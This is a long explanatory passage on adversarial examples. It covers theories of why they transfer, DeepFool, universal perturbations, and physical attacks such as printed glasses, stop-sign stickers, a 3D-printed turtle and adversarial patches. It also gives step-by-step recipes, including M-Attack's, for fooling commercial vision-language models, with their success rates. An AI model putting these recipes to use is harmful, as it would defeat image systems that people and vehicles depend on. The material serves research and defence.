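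To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but a result by Nakkiran that they cite supports the same conclusion. He constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images well. His examples also show that non-robust features cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

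The experiment does not explain why target labels rarely transfer. A new network trained on the altered images can learn the target's features because nothing else in those images predicts the label. A network trained on ordinary images also relies on visible features, which still match the original class and may outweigh the perturbation.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples transferred better when they were made on an adversarially trained network than on an ordinary one. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features, so features that survive small perturbations must also play a part in transfer. An attacker can improve transfer by using a robust network as the source.

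### Shared directions inside the network

More recently, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether superposition, the overlap in how a network represents different features internally, could explain why adversarial examples transfer between models as well as why networks are vulnerable to them.

They trained small networks to represent seven classes in two internal dimensions, and varied how the inputs were correlated. They then tested attacks made for one network on another that differed only in its random starting values. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle tended to occur together, all the networks arranged them in the same order around a circle, and 98% transferred. The circles could be rotated relative to one another,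 but the paper proves that rotation does not change the best attack.

With as many dimensions as classes, the overlap disappeared, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps in the final layer to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when they forced the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Strong weight decay raised it to 0.79 without such a bottleneck, so the effect does not require an artificially narrow layer. But these tests examined the structure of attacks on one network, and the transfer rates come from the small networks. Stevinson and colleagues also do not claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

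Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue more strongly that superposition may be a primary cause. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the unwanted overlaps stay small and the network can suppress them with its biases. An attacker can activate many overlapping features whose effects add up, and each layer passes the combined effect to the next. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of how many features a network packs into each dimension. The estimate is only a proxy, because nobody has a complete list of a trained network's features.

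The three explanations are compatible. Similar data could give networks similar features that overlap in similar ways, which would produce similar boundaries. None of the explanations yet predicts how often an attack will transfer between two particular large networks.

### Transfer attacks on vision-language models

The ensemble method is now the usual way to attack commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models write text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so the attacker picks a target image rather than a target class. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. The attacker alters the original picture until several public encoders each give it an embedding close to the target's. If the commercial model's encoder does the same, the model will describe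 the altered picture as if it were the target.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced the best-known version, M-Attack. It uses three encoders from the CLIP family, which learn to match pictures with captions:

1. Cut a random crop covering 50% to 100% of the altered image, do the same with the target image, and resize both crops.
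2. Average the cosine similarity of the two crops' embeddings over the three encoders.
3. Change every pixel value in the crop by about one grey level, in the direction that raises this average.
4. Clip the total change to 16/255 and return to step 1, 300 times in all.

The crops prevent the attack from fitting the public encoders too closely. Without them, the altered image reached the highest similarity to the target on those encoders, but the attack succeeded least often on commercial models. Using one encoder instead of three cut success by about 40%.

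To score an attack, Li and colleagues had the commercial model describe both the altered image and the target. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 images, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also succeeded 94% of the time on o1, a model that reasons before it answers. Li and colleagues suggest that this reasoning may not help because it works on text, after the image has passed through the encoder.

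Success rates fell sharply with smaller perturbation budgets. At 8/255, they were 82% for GPT-4o, 46% for Gemini 2.0 and 5% for Claude 3.5. At 4/255, they were 26%, 11% and 1%.

The same research group's M-Attack-V2, from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, addresses a weakness in the cropping step. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into a fixed grid of patches. Even a small shift of the crop changes what each patch contains, and the gradients from two overlapping crops can be nearly at right angles. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. This keeps what the gradients have in common, much as Liu's attack does across networks. M-Attack-V2 also uses four encoders with different patch sizes.

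In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched small groups of patches as well as whole images, and varied brightness and colour balance during the attack. They used five encoders and 1,000 pairs of images, and required a similarity of at least 0.5. The table compares M-Attack with these newer attacks, all at 16/255.

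| Model | Similarity required | M-Attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.3 | 40% | 60% (M-Attack-V2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 40% | 61% (M-Attack-V2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 85% | 97% (M-Attack-V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 28.5% | 69.6% (Jia and colleagues) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 53.5% | 82.2% (Jia and colleagues) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 | 30.9% | 77.6% (Jia and colleagues) |

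Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on the two GPT-6 models, but on Anthropic's it rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The comparison is approximate because a different model judged the later results, but other studies found similar trends. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), small GPT-5 models resisted transfer attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded on 69.2% of images for Claude 4.6 and 76.5% for Claude 4.7. The companies do not publish their encoders, so outsiders can't easily tell what causes the difference.

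In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on five more recent models. It succeeded 55.7% to 61.4% of the time on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Attacks still succeed less often when the perturbation budget is smaller. At 4/255, no attack in the M-Attack-V2 study succeeded more than 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models.

These success rates also depend heavily on how closely the description has to match the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that at a required similarity of 0.9, its own attack succeeded on only 3.3% of images for GPT-5.2 and 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, while M-Attack succeeded on 0.6% and 3.0%. The attacks often make a model name the target's main subject but seldom make it describe the whole target picture.

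Simple image processing offers limited protection. In tests on 100 pairs and six commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective of the six defences they tried, a learned image-cleaning method called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%.

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) instead computes one perturbation for each target and adds it to any image. The perturbation succeeded against GPT-4o 61.7% of the time on images not used to compute it.

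## Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. (2015-2016): DeepFool and one perturbation for most images

A group at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, first built DeepFool, a fast way to find a very small change that fools a network on a single image. The group then came up with the idea of reusing one perturbation on many images, and its universal attack finds that perturbation by running DeepFool repeatedly.

### DeepFool

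Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started with linear classifiers, where the smallest change has an exact formula. If a two-class model has score f(x) and weights w, and changes its answer where the score is zero, the shortest way to the boundary is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

For the four-pixel classifier, the formula gives (−0.36, +0.18, −0.09, −0.09), the L2 answer found earlier.

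With more classes, there is one boundary between the current class c and each other class k. The distance to it is the gap between the two logits divided by how fast that gap can close:

dₖ = (Z_c − Zₖ) / ‖∇Zₖ − ∇Z_c‖₂.

The nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the gradient of the top logit differs from the second's by a vector of length 1 and from the third's by a vector of length 4. Dividing each logit gap by the corresponding length gives distances of 1 and 0.5, so the third class is closer.

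A network's gradients vary from point to point, so DeepFool uses the formula repeatedly:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Treat every boundary as flat and find the nearest one.
3. Move the image onto that boundary.
4. If the label has not changed, return to step 1.
5. Enlarge the total perturbation by 2%.

Suppose that raising one pixel by t turns the score into 2 − 4t + t². The first step goes to t = 0.5, where the score is 0.25, and the second to t = 0.583, where it is 0.007. The boundary is at t = 0.586. The steps get close quickly but can stop just short, which is why DeepFool adds the 2%. In this example, that increases t to 0.595, which is past the boundary.

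The method also works for L-infinity, where it divides by the sum of the absolute weights and moves every pixel by the same amount. It is an untargeted attack because it moves the image toward the nearest boundary, whichever class that leads to. It is also greedy, so it may not find the smallest possible change.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's length, and the time per image.

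| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20, 0.11 s | 1.0, 0.02 s | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11, 0.05 s | 0.39, 0.01 s | 0.12, over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023, 1.1 s | 0.12, 0.18 s | 0.024, over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030, 0.22 s | 0.13, 0.05 s | 0.039, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027, 0.51 s | 0.035, 0.05 s | not tested |
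| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019, 0.80 s | 0.047, 0.08 s | not tested |

DeepFool matched or slightly beat L-BFGS and was more than 30 times faster. The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM is designed for L-infinity and the researchers gave it one step size per dataset, large enough to fool 90% of the images, while DeepFool adapts to each image. Measured in L-infinity, FGSM's changes were only two to three times as large as DeepFool's. Carlini and Wagner's slower search later found smaller perturbations than DeepFool did.

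Moosavi-Dezfooli's group also trained networks on DeepFool's images for five extra passes through the data. By DeepFool's own measure, the MNIST networks became about 50% more robust, while training on FGSM images made some networks less robust. The group suspected that FGSM's changes were too large, and networks did become less robust when trained on DeepFool perturbations that had been doubled or tripled. Mądry's group later had much more success training on the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size limit, so the smallest change is probably not the best one to train on.

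### Building a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes the network's label for most images:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε and P(label(x + v) ≠ label(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability on the left is the fooling rate. It counts every image whose predicted label changes, including those the network already got wrong. "Universal" refers to images, not models, as Akhtar and Mian (2018) stress in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, so the term doesn't imply that the perturbation transfers to other networks.

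The algorithm starts with v = 0 and a set of training images:

1. Take the next image x and add the current v.
2. If the label has already changed, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool on x + v to find a small extra change that alters the label, and add it to v.
4. If v is now over the budget, project it back, as PGD does.
5. After each pass through the set, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached the target, and make another pass if not.

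For example, one image might change label if its first pixel rises by 0.2, and another if its second pixel does. The algorithm builds v = (0.2, 0), then (0.2, 0.2), which fools both and has an L2 length of 0.28. If the limit is 0.25, the projection shrinks v to (0.18, 0.18), which fools neither. A small perturbation can fool thousands of images only if they share directions, because adding a separate direction for each would exceed the limit after a few images.

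### Fooling rates

The group computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class on average, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. CaffeNet is closely related to AlexNet, and VGG-F is a small, fast network.

| Network | L2 budget of 2,000 | L-infinity budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
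| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The rates on the training images were almost the same, so the perturbations had not overfitted them. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. Random noise with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed CaffeNet's label for just 10% of images.

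The universal perturbation's L2 length of 2,000 is about 4% of the length of an average ImageNet image. DeepFool, which tailors the change to each image, needed 0.27% on CaffeNet, so the universal perturbation is about 15 times as long.

Some perturbations transferred well. With the L-infinity budget, the one made on VGG-19 fooled the other five networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images. The one made on GoogLeNet fooled the other five on 39.2% to 46.2%.

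When the group recorded which wrong labels GoogLeNet gave, a few dominant labels kept appearing. Most classes went to one of these labels, although nothing in the algorithm asks for any particular one. The group's guess is that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which makes them easy to reach from many starting points. (Adversarial reprogramming also uses one fixed pattern, but there each input has to get its own useful answer.)

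Training on universal perturbations was a weak defence. The researchers made ten for VGG-F and trained the network further, adding one of the ten to about half of the images. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the rate was 80.0%. Many different universal perturbations exist, and shuffling the training images produced new ones that were nearly at right angles to one another.

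### Shared directions and curved boundaries

To find out what the images have in common, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest path to the decision boundary for many validation images. Most of these paths lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have needed a length of around 20,000, about the same as random noise that fools the network. A random vector of length 2,000 combining the subspace's 100 most important directions fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary noise and 85% for the perturbation the algorithm computed.

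Shared routes are therefore only part of the explanation, as the group accepted in a follow-up. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that if boundaries are flat and the routes lie in m dimensions, some vector of length proportional to √m fools the classifier on most images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. A linear classifier with L classes has at most L − 1 such dimensions, so it is always vulnerable. With two classes, though, adding the vector can fool the classifier on only one of them, because it moves images in the other class further from the boundary. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the bound is too loose to explain such small perturbations.

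Their second theorem uses curvature. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 1 unit to the right of an image. If the boundary is a vertical line, moving straight up never reaches it. If the boundary is a circle of radius 5 that bends around the image, moving up by 3 reaches it. If the boundary bends like this along the same direction for most images, moving them in that direction will fool the classifier on most of them, even if their nearest boundary points lie in different directions.

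The group tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network. They measured the curvature near 100 training images, found the directions with the highest average curvature, and drew random vectors from the subspace those directions span. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors drawn from the shared routes did much worse. Two different CIFAR-10 networks also had some of these curved directions in common, which would help explain transfer.

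In most directions, the boundary near an image has almost no curvature, so random noise would hardly encounter the bends that a universal perturbation exploits. These bends are therefore compatible with the evidence from Ford's group that boundaries near images are roughly flat, despite the apparent conflict.

### The perturbation as a feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, explain the effect by how images and perturbations each influence the network's output, rather than by decision boundaries. They gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two as separate inputs, and compared the three lists of 1,000 logits. When the perturbation was moderate random noise, the logits for the sum had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the image. When it was a universal perturbation aimed at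 "sea lion", that correlation was close to zero, and the logits for the sum followed those for the perturbation. They concluded that universal perturbations are features, and that images behave like noise to them.

The effect was weaker for an untargeted universal perturbation and reversed for perturbations made for one image. Those perturbations only work together with their image, and the logits still followed the image more than the perturbation, even though the label was wrong.

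Zhang and colleagues computed targeted universal perturbations without the network's training data, using unrelated photographs, including a collection of pictures of places. These perturbations worked almost as well as ones computed from ImageNet's own images, which roughly fits the idea that images are just background noise. On average, they produced the chosen label on roughly 43% to 75% of ImageNet images, depending on the network. Plain white images and random noise worked less well as backgrounds, so the photographs must contribute something.

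Their algorithm is also simpler than the one from 2016. It averages the gradient of a margin loss over 32 images at a time and updates the perturbation with Adam. When run without a target label on ImageNet's training images, it raised the fooling rate on VGG-19 from 77.8% to 94.98% at the same budget. The chosen label rarely transferred to other networks. The "sea lion" perturbations produced that label on another network at most 1.63% of the time, except between VGG-16 and VGG-19.

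Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that their targeted universal perturbations, when magnified, contain shapes people can recognise, such as bird and cat heads. The regions that look most like the target class also fool the network most often when used alone. The perturbations keep some of their effect when shifted sideways, while perturbations made for one image work no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Brown and colleagues' patches go further by confining a universal attack to one region.

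But these features predict the real classes poorly. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Ilyas's group trained a network on altered images with wrong labels. With ten broad ImageNet classes, a network trained on perturbations made for single images classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly. A network trained on universal perturbations classified 23.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Universal perturbations also transferred less often. A pattern that has to work on every image apparently can't use most of the subtle cues that Ilyas and colleagues described.

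### Computing once and reusing

An attacker who holds a universal perturbation can alter a new image by adding the perturbation to it, without gradients, queries or further optimisation. They can compute the perturbation before they know which images they will attack, and pass it to someone with no access to any model. However, the change is larger than an image-specific attack needs, some images keep their label, and a defender could learn to look for the fixed pattern.

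Attacks on vision-language models show how much an ordinary perturbation loses when someone reuses it. M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 91.2% of the images it was computed on. When *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* moved the same perturbations to other images, the rate was 3.4%. The paper's own universal attack, with its 61.7% on new images, computes each perturbation from 20 images, and this number matters a great deal:

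| Images used to compute the perturbation | Success on those images | Success on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% |

A perturbation made from only a few images can rely on details specific to those images. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and a loose similarity threshold of 0.3, the attack succeeded on new images 56.7% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 15.9% of the time against a Claude model.

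An untargeted attack can use the same perturbation for every image and model. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a perturbation that pushes an image's embedding away from its original value on as many CLIP encoders as possible. They collected 64 public encoders, but each step of the attack uses only 16, favouring those that the perturbation fools least and those that earlier steps seldom used.

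At 12/255, this single perturbation cut the accuracy of nine other encoders by an average of 75.6% of its original value across eight image datasets, compared with 48.4% for a perturbation made on one encoder. The first perturbation also made vision-language models worse at describing photographs, although the attack never used those models. On one standard captioning test, BLIP2's score fell by 64.1% and LLaVA's by 29.6%.

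The number of available encoders seems to matter more than the rule for choosing among them. With a pool of 16, picking four at random at each step gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the full rule. Using one encoder per step instead of all 16 cut the computation from 8 GPU-days to 0.3, with similar results. Many of the perturbations look to people like buildings mixed with scraps of lettering, but CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese, so if these patterns are features, they are not always ones a person would name.

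Recent papers apply universal perturbations to other settings. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that take several images at once, and aims to disrupt their handling of clean images as well as altered ones. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that transfer is still limited when the budget is small. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found no earlier tests of universal attacks on vision-language models that drive cars. It argues that such tests are needed because someone who puts an adversarial patch beside a road may not know which model a passing car uses.

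## Brown et al. (2017): patches that work when printed and placed in a scene

An attacker trying to fool a camera system can usually change only what is in front of the lens, not the image file. The printer, lighting, viewing angle and sensor all alter the result before it reaches the classifier. Researchers found several ways around these problems in 2016 and 2017. Brown et al. built on that work to make a sticker that anyone can print and place in a scene without knowing what else will be in the image.

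### Printed photographs, glasses and road signs

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs on an office printer, without doing anything to help the adversarial images survive printing. They photographed the pages with a handheld phone and used QR codes in the corners of each page to crop the pictures automatically. The table shows Inception v3's accuracy on the adversarial images at ε = 16 (out of 255). The last column gives the share of adversarial images that fooled the network before printing but were classified correctly afterward.

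| Attack | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on the photographs | Attacks undone by printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely-class version | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Each row comes from about 100 random images. On photographs of the unaltered versions, accuracy was 71% to 80%.

The attack that succeeded most often on digital files succeeded least often once the images were printed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the repeated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. Even among images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, printing undid 87.5% of the least-likely-class attacks.

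*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with six images and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations failed once printed. The attacks worked, often reducing accuracy to zero, when they computed the loss from the network's output on the photographed printout and computed gradients as if printing left the image unchanged. The same approximation had broken the PixelDefend defence.

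Printing destroys small changes because it introduces larger errors. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that a digital attack on face recognition that could alter the whole face changed the pixels by an average of 1.7 levels, while printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9. They therefore confined the attack to a pair of eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there change as much as necessary.

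They optimised the frames over a set of photographs of the wearer, shifting and rotating the frames slightly at each step. Two penalties made the result easier to print and photograph. One is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patterns. The other is the non-printability score, which multiplies a colour's distances from 30 printable colours, so it is zero for those colours and small for colours close to one of them.

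Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair, in front of a camera in a windowless room. The attacked networks were trained to recognize 10 and 143 people. Frames designed to hide the wearer's identity worked in 80% to 100% of photographs. Frames designed to make the wearer pass as a randomly assigned person worked in 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target. Requiring a minimum confidence before accepting a match reduced the success rates of the two weakest impersonations to zero and that of another from 88% to 48%. According to *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026), a later attack that used generative networks to design the glasses succeeded at impersonation in an average of 67.58% of video frames.

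Road signs are harder to attack because a car sees them from many distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. To choose the positions, their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), first computes a perturbation for the whole sign with a penalty that concentrates it in the most vulnerable areas. It then restricts the perturbation to sticker shapes in those areas and computes it again, averaging the loss over real photographs of signs in varied conditions and artificially altered copies.

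The network labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary test. In video taken from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second network gave the label the attacker chose in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

The researchers made white-box attacks on classifiers they had trained themselves, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With rougher automatic crops, the average success rates fell to 70% and 60%. Some of the successes in the stationary tests were also narrow. From five feet away at 45 degrees, the first network gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

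A car also has to detect a sign before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data from Eykholt's group and reached the conclusion in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool detectors.

### Expectation over transformation

A small movement of the camera can spoil an attack, as the four-pixel classifier shows. The L-infinity attack changed the pixels by (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and lowered the score from 2 to 0. If the camera moves so that every value shifts one place to the left and the first wraps around to the end, the unaltered image scores 1.1 and the altered one scores 2.1. The perturbation now strengthens the "A" classification.

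Changing the pixels by (−0.425, 0, +0.125, −0.425) brings the score to zero in both positions. No change with a smaller L-infinity norm does this, so an attacker who does not know the camera's position needs a change 70% larger than one who does.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a general way to find such changes, called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as random rotations, shifts and changes of lighting, and looks for the altered image x′ that solves

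maximise E_t∼T [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

E stands for the average over random transformations and y for the target label. The distance d compares the altered and original images after the transformation, because that is what the camera captures. Athalye and colleagues measure this distance in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people, and λ sets its weight. At each step, the attacker draws new transformations, averages the gradients over them and moves the image in the resulting direction.

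Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the network assigned the attacker's randomly chosen label to an average of 96.4% of transformed copies. The transformations included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifts, noise and changes in brightness.

For solid objects, the attacker changes the colours on the surface, and the transformation produces a picture of the object from a random viewpoint. For a given viewpoint, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. In simulation, Athalye and colleagues tried 20 target labels on each of ten objects, and the network gave the target label to 83.4% of views on average. Success varied much more between objects and targets than it did for flat images.

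They then 3D-printed an altered turtle and an altered baseball, and included errors in the printed colours among the transformations. The network had correctly classified unaltered prints of both objects every time. The table shows how it classified 100 photographs of each altered object.

| Object | Target label | Gave the target label | Gave another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
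| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle".

Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because, they argue, artificial transformations can miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues reply that taking and preparing many photographs for each attack may be impractical, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to solid objects. The turtle result suggests that a crude simulation can be enough, at least when the attacker has the network's parameters. But EOT offers no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution, and a wider distribution generally requires a larger change. Some distributions make the attack impossible, such as one that replaces every pixel with a random value.

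### Making the patch

The turtle still had to look like a turtle, but Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped that requirement in *Adversarial Patch*. Their attack replaces one region of the image with a patch that can contain any colours, and leaves every pixel outside it unchanged. Like a universal perturbation, the patch has to work on images that the attacker has never seen.

They define an operator A(p, x, l, t) that applies the transformation t to the patch p, for example by rotating or resizing it, and then pastes the result onto the image x at location l. The patch is the solution to

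maximise over p: E_x,t,l [ log P(y | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

This is EOT with the average taken over background images and positions as well as transformations. To train the patch, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. Draw random training images, and a random position, size and rotation for the patch in each.
2. Paste the current patch into the images and compute the network's probability for the target label.
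3. Use backpropagation to find how that probability changes with each pixel of the patch, and update those pixels.

The patch has to produce the target label almost by itself, because no single background appears often enough to be useful. Brown and colleagues point out that one person could therefore make a patch and share it online for others to print.

### Five networks, a banana and a phone app

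Brown's team chose "toaster" as the target label and used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared three ways of making the patch. In the first, they trained and tested it on a single network. In the second, an ensemble attack, they trained it on all five at once and averaged its success over the same five. In the third, a black-box attack, they trained it on four networks and tested it on the fifth. They used an ordinary picture of a toaster as the control.

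For each patch size, Brown et al. pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test images. All three kinds of patch were far more effective than the toaster picture. But the patches had to be much larger than the changes that fool a network on one known image, because each patch had to produce a chosen label on any background and in any position.

The black-box test was probably easier than attacking an unknown model. VGG16 and VGG19 differ mainly in depth, and Xception's design derives from Inception's, so for four of the five networks, the patch was trained on a similar network even when the target itself was held out.

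In the best-known demonstration, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box result, because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to make the patch.

Brown and colleagues also disguised the patch as a tie-dye peace sign by restricting it to the sign's shape and penalising its L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern during training. The disguised patches kept much of their effect. The researchers argue that people who notice such a sticker may take it for art, and that many systems run without anyone checking each image.

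The printed patch worked much less well on Demitasse, an image-recognition phone app whose model the researchers had not used. It had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown's team suggests this may be because they did not correct for printing, for example with a penalty like Sharif's. The app differed from the digital black-box test in both its model and its use of a camera, so the result does not show which difference weakened the attack.

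### Whether the patch is simply the most salient object

Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. In image classification, a photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which object stands out most.

The toaster control fits this explanation, since the patch apparently gives the network stronger evidence of a toaster than a picture of one does. For "toaster" to reach 99%, its logit must exceed the banana's by at least 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99. The patch could create that gap by raising the toaster's logit, as the salience account implies, or by lowering the banana's. But the probabilities from the table-top scene are compatible with either.

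Brown and colleagues also used this explanation to predict how the patch would affect object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label each box separately. Because a detector does not have to choose one object per picture, they expected it to label the patch a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the picture.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, show a scene containing the toaster patch that they gave to Faster R-CNN, a common object detector. The detector still recognised all the real objects, as predicted, but the patch had no effect. This is weak evidence against the other half of the prediction, because the patch was made for classifiers and the detectors in the paper's main experiments knew only 20 classes, none of which was a toaster. If the picture came from one of those detectors, it could not have labelled the patch a toaster.

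Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, raise a more serious difficulty for the salience explanation. They optimised a patch against the detector YOLOv3 so that it suppressed nearly every detection in the image, including those of objects it did not touch, and demonstrated it on live webcam video. A patch can therefore interfere with the detection of distant objects even when the model is free to report every object. This does not strictly refute Brown et al.'s prediction, which concerned a patch trained to look like a toaster, but salience in a one-label task can't be the whole reason that patches work.

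### Patches against detectors

Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Liu and Yang's team counts about 20,000 regions per image, far more than a patch trained to change a single label can influence. YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and classes for every cell in one pass. To attack either kind of detector, DPatch changes the loss to cover the boxes' positions as well as their labels. In the targeted version, the attacker trains the patch until the detector treats the patch's area as the only object in the picture.

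The researchers pasted patches of 40 by 40 pixels or smaller into test images and measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100% that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Detector | No patch | Targeted patch made on this detector | Patch made on the other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 75.10% | 0.98% | 1.72% |
| YOLO | 65.7% | 1.85% | 0.02% |

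The paper's text gives a score of zero for both detectors under untargeted patches, but its per-class figures average 2.9% for Faster R-CNN and 3.4% for YOLO. Either way, the patches made the detectors almost useless. The tests were digital, though, and nothing blurred or recoloured the patch.

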